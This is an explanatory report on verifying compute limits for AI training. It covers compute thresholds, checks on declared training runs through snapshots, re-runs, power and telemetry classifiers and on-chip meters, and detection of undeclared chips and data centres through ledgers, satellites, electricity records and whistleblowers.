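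Even that interval may understate the uncertainty. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain, whereas Ho's estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. They attribute most of the difference to the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so if they are right, progress for small models was much slower than the average. A regulator should not assume that one halving time applies to every threshold.

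Growing budgets push more models over a threshold, even as efficiency allows some capable models to stay under it. Erben and colleagues report that the compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a threshold set at the compute of the largest run would equal a tenth of the largest run's compute after about a year and a half. The regulator would then examine many models that were no longer near the frontier. With a cost test like the one in SB 1047, the law would cover fewer of the models above 10²⁶ operations as computing became cheaper, because $100 million would buy more operations.

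Given these trends, a regulator would lower the threshold as algorithms improved to keep covering the same capabilities, but raise it to keep covering only the leading models. Erben and colleagues prefer to cover only the leading models, because a regulator can thoroughly examine only a limited number of models and society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once alarming. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Alternatively, they suggest a moving threshold, set for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest known run.

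Raising the threshold would reduce unnecessary work, but it would remove the automatic duties from models that may be as capable as the ones the Act originally covered. The case for raising it is therefore strongest if the AI Office uses its power to designate models below the new threshold. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

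Initial training compute is also a weaker indicator of a model's capability than it once was, according to Erben and colleagues. One reason is that some recent systems improve their answers by doing more computation each time someone asks a question, which does not count as training. Another is that developers now rely more on synthetic data and models that learn from their own attempts.

Supporters such as Pistillo and colleagues reply that a threshold is only a first filter. The EU rules largely work this way, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that the threshold missed. Erben and colleagues found that other measures available before release did worse overall. The reply is much weaker for a treaty that bans runs above a fixed limit, because compute alone determines whether a run is allowed. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible with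 a tenth of the permitted compute, a state could build it without breaking the treaty.

Regulators need compute totals for new models to correct a threshold, but few outside estimates exist for the closed models of 2026 because their developers seldom publish the parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours needed for either formula. Erben and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2025. Only DeepSeek, among the makers of reasoning models they considered, had shared detailed information about its training, and they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. EU notifications should give the Commission better figures, but outside researchers may never see them because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

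## Checking that a declared training run is what it claims to be

Suppose the owner of the imagined data centre declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on all 10,000 H100s, lasting from March to May. A regulator can recalculate the total, but the parameters, tokens and chip-hours all come from the owner. To get independent evidence, an inspector has to find out what the chips computed, and the owner will resist any method that could reveal the model.

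*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposed a method for checking declared training runs that later work still builds on. The method is designed for developers who might cheat, but only if they could still appear honest. The inspector therefore only has to make cheating risky, not impossible.

### Snapshots, a training record and a partial re-run

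The first evidence comes from the chips during the run. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of it. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's examples, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies that part to the owner's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that would be completely different if a single number in the copy changed. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the inspector trusts. It does not reveal the model, but the owner can no longer substitute a different one without detection.

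The developer keeps a record of the run. It contains the training settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved at regular intervals.

After the run, the inspector picks chips at random, compares their serial numbers with the registry, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer must supply the matching checkpoint and the record of the run that produced it. The inspector then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, a computer repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If they agree, the inspector can take the model's size and the number of tokens from the record and calculate the training compute without relying on the declared total.

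Inspectors would need to check only a small number of chips to find large-scale cheating. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 chips spent a month on something other than the declared run. At one snapshot every ten days, each of those chips would have about a 95% chance of logging at least one. By Shavit's formula, inspecting 24 chips would give a 90% chance of finding a snapshot that doesn't fit the declaration.

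Smaller runs are much harder to catch. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP requires 771 inspections a year, while a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, requires about 24,300. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. That estimate assumes a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, which has probably been passed already at recent growth rates. The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the stock, so an inspection agency would have to keep growing or concentrate on larger runs.

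The design also needs chips with suitable security features, which many older chips lack. The firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips until someone finds a reliable way to tell them apart.

### How many segments to re-run

The part of a run between two checkpoints is a segment. If a share *p* of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs *n* of them:

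chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a run's segments are false, the chance that 300 random samples include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cankaya tabulates other cases in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With 100 samples, the chance is 63%. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 samples give a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes 3,000. The chance doesn't depend on the length of the run, so a run with ten times as many segments needs no more samples if the same fraction is false.

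The result depends on several assumptions. The inspector must choose the segments at random, and only after the developer has committed to the whole record. Otherwise, the developer could prepare the ones that will be checked. Re-running a false segment must also expose it every time. If it did so only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 samples would fall from 95% to 78%. And the sample only includes segments from the record, so it provides no evidence about a second run that the developer left out.

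Whether 1% is good enough depends on the rule. For a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 3 × 10²³, about as much as training GPT-3 took. That would hardly matter to a regulator applying the EU threshold of 10²⁵. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval for any training above 10²² FLOP. To rule out false segments adding up to that amount, an inspector would need about 9,000 samples.

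Re-running the sampled segments takes substantial computing power. If the developer divided the 90-day run into 10,000 segments of 13 minutes each, 300 samples would be 3% of the run. A facility with 300 H100s would need about another 90 days to repeat them at the same efficiency. Shorter segments would take less computing to repeat, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints. Shavit expects each checkpoint to take up terabytes, so even 10,000 would fill at least 10 petabytes.

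### Why a repeated run comes out differently

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, and if it adds another 4, it gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. In a large training run, the chips may combine their results in a slightly different order each time, so the results of two runs with the same data and settings gradually diverge.

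Shavit proposes accepting a re-run if its result is close enough to the declared one. This approach comes from earlier research on proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the original test. Allowing any difference between the results also gives a dishonest developer some room to alter the model without detection.

More recent experiments have made training exactly repeatable. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run whose developers fixed the order of every operation so that an auditor can replay a whole cluster's work on one device and get the same result to the last bit. The slowdown grew with the size of the cluster. Combining results in a fixed order took 13% longer than the usual method on two servers, but 3.5 times as long on six. Hashing reduced training speed by 5% on one server and 22% on six. With both in place, each of the six servers ran at 71%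 of the speed of a server working alone, though part of that loss would occur in any cluster.

The imagined data centre has about 1,250 servers, so these figures are weak evidence of how much overhead exact repeatability would add there. The trend is discouraging, because Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) achieved exact replay for fine-tuning, but only where the hardware and software matched the original, and an inspector may not have matching chips. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues reduced this problem by working out how three generations of Nvidia chips round their results. This let them reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor in every test. Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of the work in training.

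Cankaya thinks developers can avoid most of the slowdown by recording the details that affect rounding, such as the chip type, the software versions and how many inputs the chips processed together. An auditor's computer could then imitate the original arithmetic. So far Cankaya has demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model answering prompts, which is much simpler than a training run on thousands of chips.

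Exact replay would make mismatches easier to find, but inspectors would still have to work out what caused them. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, and some innocent errors are almost certain over 90 days on 10,000 chips. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but cheats could take advantage if inspectors excused them all as faults. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance how an investigation would proceed.

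A harder problem is that a record can be repeatable without being a true account of the original run. A developer with something to hide might spend more than the cost of the run on constructing a false record. Shavit suggests several defences:

- the model must start from random numbers that the inspector can regenerate;
- the developer must commit to the settings and the order of the data before training;
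- the inspector should keep some of the tests secret.

The second defence works poorly for reinforcement learning because the model generates much of its training data during training. Developers use reinforcement learning more now than they did in 2023. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem, and exact arithmetic alone does not solve it.

### Checking a model without seeing it

A re-run requires the model and the training data, which the developer will not want to hand over. Shavit therefore proposes that the two sides set up a small cluster they both trust and disconnect it from outside networks. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the record, and later loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the sampled segments and reports whether they passed. It could also test whether the model or its data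 broke any other rule.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a neutral data centre that rival states would build, guard and inspect together. Each state would need to be sure that no one had tampered with the equipment.

Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever trust a modern chip. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture without changing its visible layout. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

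Cankaya would instead put at least three small computer clusters inside the developer's data centre, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The clusters would receive the same files and run the same checks, and nothing would leave the room unless their answers agreed. The parties would need to trust only simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that copy a signal and devices that let light through in only one direction.

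Checking a declared training run in a dedicated room at the data centre keeps the model on the owner's premises, but every monitored data centre would need such a room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak. One shared facility would be easier to guard, although developers would have to send it their most valuable files.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for either. This cryptographic method lets a developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the model or the data. However, the proofs are slow to generate. In an experiment that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself would take about 0.4 seconds at 40% of the chip's peak speed, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long.

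Proving only a sample of a model's answers may take little enough compute to be practical. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 GPUs could use 100 of them to prove about 11,000 answers a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rules.

Training is more demanding to prove. In *OPEN-1B*, each training step covered 4.7 million tokens. At the speed of that experiment, proving only the forward passes of one step of that size for a 13-billion-parameter model would occupy an A100 for three weeks, and the backward passes would add more time. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not reproduce the chips' rounding unless they include a computationally heavy simulation of it. Cankaya keeps the proofs as a fallback in case the technology improves.

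### Power, telemetry and network traffic

Other checks do not require access to the model, the data or the training record, but can at least show whether the chips were training a model at the declared times.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did one of 25 other tasks. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before.

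Training is recognisable mainly by regular, brief dips in the current the chip draws. These occur when the chip updates the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step. Inference has no such step because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule designed for the update step raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an owner who used the slowest one would need more than three times as much time or as many chips.

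Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their software distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and no measurable slowdown. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. It also did badly when they trained it on consumer GPUs and tested it on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need examples from the kind of hardware it was checking.

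Earlier results were less complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy on a research cluster where nobody was trying to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari also cite WAVE, a system that distinguished types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy. Its measurements were so detailed that the chip took 13 to 54 times as long to do its work.

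Even 98% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook other work for training about 3% of the time, so a single check of 10,000 chips doing inference would flag about 300. Repeated checks would help, because a real training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while random errors should vary from one check to the next. Repeated checks would not help if an unusual but legitimate task caused the same error every time.

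The owner's software also reports the telemetry, so a dishonest owner could falsify it unless the chip protected the readings. A separate probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a third option, in which an outsider infers how busy a chip is from its speed and memory behaviour, without trusting its firmware. These signals are evidence that the chip is active, but not of what it is being used for.

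None of these methods measures the training compute, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining them with re-runs. An inspector would re-run parts of the declared work to confirm it, then compare the declared total with an estimate of all the work the chips had done, based on sensors such as power meters. If the owner had declared only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 90 days, about half the data centre's work would be missing from the declaration.

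If the inspector could establish utilisation only to within five percentage points, say between 35% and 45%, up to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could go unnoticed, which is four times the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The chips' own power readings may not reduce this uncertainty much. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia states an accuracy of 5% only for two old generations of chips and gives no figure for the energy counter in the A100's processor.

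Network traffic contains much more information. Cankaya would put simple devices called network taps on the cables into and out of a group of servers. The taps would send the inspector hashes of all the traffic, and the developer would keep the traffic itself. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the three clusters would open the matching traffic and repeat the computation behind it. The developer could not change the record undetected, because the inspector would already have the hashes.

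The method suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model's users as a self-contained group. The heaviest traffic stays inside the group, so the taps only have to handle what crosses its boundary, such as prompts, answers, file transfers and management commands. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the inspector must either treat the entire cluster as one group or tap its fastest internal links, and engineers are still testing whether that is practical. The building also needs protection against hidden radio or power-line signals that could bypass the taps.

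### Counting operations on the chip

A meter inside the chip could replace the estimate of utilisation with a count. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and firmware can read them and change how they work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this design as the cheapest and the weakest against a dishonest owner.

A second design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and would stop part of the chip if the allowance ran out before a regulator renewed it. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but none would have a protective enclosure.

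The third design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, from James Petrie and colleagues. It places a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. All instructions and data to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can count FLOP, avoid counting the same work twice and record hashes of the training data. The design is flexible because the parties could later load new rules, such as one requiring several governments to approve any run above a limit.

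A simple meter would show the inspector how many operations each chip had performed, but not whether they belonged to one model or several. FlexHEG, which would pass all of a chip's traffic through another processor, could connect the operations to a particular run. Nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

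Either design would take years to deploy. The taxonomy cites an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. The H100s in the imagined data centre would probably be obsolete by then.

### What works today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates each method on a four-step scale. "Deployable" methods have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" methods are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods are only concepts.

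| Method | Rating in April 2026 | What it could show about the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable | The chips exist and are in the building |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Deployable | How many chip-hours the customer used |
| Workload classification | Deployable if the owner cooperates, near-term if not | Whether the chips were training |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough checks, near-term for identifying AI work | Whether the site was as busy as declared |
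| Secure processing areas on the chip | Requires R&D | Which code and data the chip used |
| Snapshots and re-runs | Requires R&D | Whether the training record is true |
| On-chip metering and FlexHEG | Requires R&D | How many operations the chips performed |
| Joint cryptographic approval of runs | Speculative | That all parties agreed to the run beforehand |

Some of these ratings already look cautious because the tests on disguised training came out after April, as did *OPEN-1B* and *ReplayAudit*, two small working prototypes of exact re-runs. They do not yet show that the methods would work on a run across thousands of chips with an uncooperative owner.

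The main disagreement is about secure processing areas (usually called confidential computing), which hide a computation even from the chip's owner and let the chip sign a statement of which code it ran. Harack and colleagues say some leading chips already have this feature and think it could be rolled out quickly. The taxonomy is less optimistic because the H100's version does not work across several GPUs and so could not cover the declared run. Cankaya would not rely on it between rival states, because each would suspect the other of having compromised the supplier.

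All three groups that compare on-chip features with add-on devices see advantages in add-on devices. Harack and colleagues think new network devices could be ready after several months of focused work, compared with several years for new chip features. Cankaya aims for a timeline of weeks or months and a cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%. This looks optimistic, because the same working paper lists important parts that nobody has built. Baker and colleagues agree that add-on devices could work with existing chips, but think the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. They also expect on-chip features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

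Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around all of these technical checks until research advances much further. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology, so they could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states cannot verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

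A domestic regulator is in a better position because it has legal power over the developer. It can compare the training record with the cloud provider's bills and have the developer rerun a few segments of the training under supervision. Cankaya's objection would still apply in both settings, because even a correct total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP does not show what the developer trained the model to do.

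## Finding chips and training runs that nobody declared

All the checks on a declared run start from the owner's declaration, so they cannot reveal a second building that the owner never mentioned. To confirm that a declaration is complete, an inspector has to show that there are no undeclared chips or training runs. A search that finds none is weak evidence of this unless it would probably have found them if they existed.

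Inspections of declared material can miss undeclared activity, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. During that time, Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site the inspectors visited.

Baker and colleagues divide completeness into two tasks. The first is to account for everything that known data centres have computed. The second is to establish that nobody has hidden a data centre, or a large number of chips in scattered places, which requires counting the world's chips.

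### The chip ledger

The count is a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped

Suppose factories have made 5 million H100-equivalents, and owners have registered 4.7 million and reported another 250,000 as scrapped. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for, or 1% of the total. At 40% of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 59 days, while the 10,000 in the imagined data centre would need about 293 days. The real stock at the end of 2025 was about four times as large as in this example, so 1% of it would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could do the same run in 15 days.

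A chip that is unaccounted for may be awaiting installation rather than hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who owns the world's AI computing capacity, counts most chips when the vendor delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers. Installation can take weeks or months more. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If each TPU took six weeks to go from Broadcom to a working server, more than 900,000 H100-equivalents would be shipped but not yet running at any time. A registry could account for these chips by recording the assembler as the temporary owner.

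False scrap reports are more dangerous because they make the ledger balance. If owners kept running a fifth of the 250,000 chips reported as scrapped, another 50,000 would be missing and the subtraction would not reveal them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to show how many AI chips can be traced using public information. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide (apparently H100-equivalents), Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million H100s could reach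 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

Chip counts are least certain for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI services to estimate that the country has between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Such estimates are too imprecise to detect even a very large treaty violation, so a treaty would need declarations from chip owners and production figures from chip factories.

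### How large a gap a limit can tolerate

A monitoring gap is tolerable if the missing chips could not break the limit before someone found them:

largest tolerable gap = limit in FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds until discovery)

For H100s at 40% of peak speed, this gives:

| Training limit | Discovery within 90 days | Discovery within a year | One-year gap as a share of 5 million |
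|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 chips | 80,000 chips | 1.6% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 chips | 8,000 chips | 0.16% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 chips | 800 chips | 0.016% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 chips | 80 chips | 0.0016% |

A cheat who trained with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the chips' speed, which would roughly halve every figure. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A 1% error in the ledger would therefore be acceptable under the loosest limit but hundreds of times too large under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

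The IAEA does a similar calculation. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency also aims to detect a diversion within a set time, which is one month for separated plutonium. By analogy, the significant quantity would be 8,000 H100-equivalents if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a search takes a year.

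Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an honest count can be exact, and a gap in the ledger comes from a missing record or a lie. At a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when it measures the total. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes a year, so a 1% error there would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors use cameras and seals to make up for this uncertainty.

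In another respect, chips are harder to account for than plutonium, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, while the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has been falling. If it keeps halving every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a regulator who lowered the compute limit to match would have to cut the tolerable gap from 8,000 chips to 1,000 within two years.

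### Watching factories and borders

Factory monitoring would supply the ledger's first entry, a count of the chips made. No international agency monitors AI chip factories, so there is no record of what such monitoring would detect. TechInsights found the TSMC die in Huawei's accelerator only after the die had left the factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. A known factory that under-reports its output is the more realistic problem. Inspectors could compare the factory's figures with those of its suppliers, since each accelerator needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much of each the leading chip designers use. If memory makers had sold enough for 5.2 million accelerators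 but packaging plants had reported 5 million, someone would have to explain the 200,000 difference. Faulty parts and stockpiles might account for it, so the comparison would be precise only if factories reported those too.

Customs records can show where chips went next. Epoch AI estimates from import and domestic production data that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. These national shares do not identify individual data centres. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* also points out that standard customs codes are too broad to distinguish AI accelerators from ordinary processors and PCs.

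An importer's own paperwork can be more specific. C4ADS used transaction records to identify suspicious shipments that may have contained only a few hundred chips, so a shipment does not have to reach a fixed size to be detectable in customs data. These data are useful only if the shipper describes the goods honestly, and they do not cover chips that a country makes and uses at home.

### Looking for a building

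A data centre is recognisable from above mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, with cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on an ordinary building of that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

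The most direct test cited is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is one open-source study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The imagined data centre is right at the classifier's detection limit. Detecting sites of that size would be nearly good enough for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, where the tolerable gap over a year is 8,000 chips. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a site a tenth of that size would matter, and a satellite would probably miss it.

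How easily a site can be detected depends on its power use, so the amount of computing capacity that could go unnoticed depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers. That is about 2 kW per H100-equivalent, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for H100s. A 10 MW site would therefore hold only about 5,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips, but could hold well over 10,000 with more efficient ones.

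Researchers also have to know where to look. In its public search, Epoch combined satellite images with permits and company documents. It concentrated on the largest sites, but located buildings for only 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that it may miss obscure sites below 100 MW, and that these could add up to a significant amount of compute.

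Thermal images can show whether a known building is in use. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, reports in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* that it flew a drone over a 50 MW data centre in Vineland and found the rooftop coolers uniformly cold, even though the site was supposed to have started up in October 2025. A treaty inspector would need permission to fly, which a government with something to hide could refuse.

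All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. One suggestion for hiding the heat is to put the chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 steel pods on the seabed. It would give off 150 to 200 MW of heat, but at a depth of 35 metres a normal coastal current would disperse the heat so much that the surface temperature would change by less than its natural variation.

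Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's electrical transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 km away. That would usually mean placing them in the suspect state's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms make noise at the same frequencies.

Building such a site would be much harder to hide than running it. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and satellites can track them. Repairs would also be difficult. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about 47 times a day. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better with a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the hardware and deliveries attract little attention.

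### Electricity and Malaysia's disclosure plan

Chips need just as much electricity underground. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much as a small city, and Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried transmission lines. Utility records could also reveal smaller sites, because AI chips can run day and night while most commercial buildings use less power at night.

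Many other customers have the same pattern of electricity use. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW, and many factories run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which investigators could probably check one by one. A site using 0.1 MW, enough for 100 H100s, would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. There seems to be no public case where electricity records alone exposed a secret AI data centre.

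On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would require data centres to disclose both their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them.

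Malaysia's government needs to know which chips are in the country's data centres and who is using them, but existing rules provide little of that information. Malaysia requires a permit to export US-made AI chips but no licence to import them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Finding the buildings is not difficult. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are running. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts the combined maximum demand of all 117 at about 23,500 MW, an average of 200 MW each, which is far above the minimum size that satellites can detect.

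Power data would expose a large diversion more easily than a small one. If the owner of the imagined data centre shipped 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s abroad, its demand would fall from about 10 MW to 9 MW. A regulator could not easily distinguish this drop from a month in which all the chips were present but were used less. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that rated power differs between chip models, and that cooling and other equipment use an unknown share of the power. It calls for physical audits or tracking of individual chips. The minister had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would visit.

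The plan has since narrowed. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. That suits a government trying to satisfy Washington, but an international ledger would also need to include Huawei's chips. The Digital Ministry is still collecting customer information, and operators that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips. The ministry expects to present a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, so the disclosure duty is not yet law.

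### Inspections on request, intelligence and informants

An inspector inside a building can recognise even a single rack of AI chips, but first needs a reason to choose that building and the government's consent to enter it. In 1993, the IAEA found that its measurements contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, and asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had good evidence that North Korea's declaration was false, but they still could not see what was at the sites.

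A treaty could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that a government would gain less by keeping inspectors out. Other members would still have to be willing to request inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

Intelligence agencies can find evidence that justifies a search. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. This suggests that agencies can detect underground sites, although nobody knows how many they have missed. A government may also be reluctant to share its evidence if doing so would expose a source.

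Staff can report a site of any size, but a small site has fewer people who might do so. Suppose each person who knows about a secret data centre has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 200 people and about 10% with ten. A state could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, so that nobody has to find a safe way to make contact.

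Money can make people more willing to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of fines for breaking export controls. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of the Act becoming law and begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It would update the informant every 30 days, and employers could not punish staff for lawful reports. The rewards would come from a fund financed by the fines.

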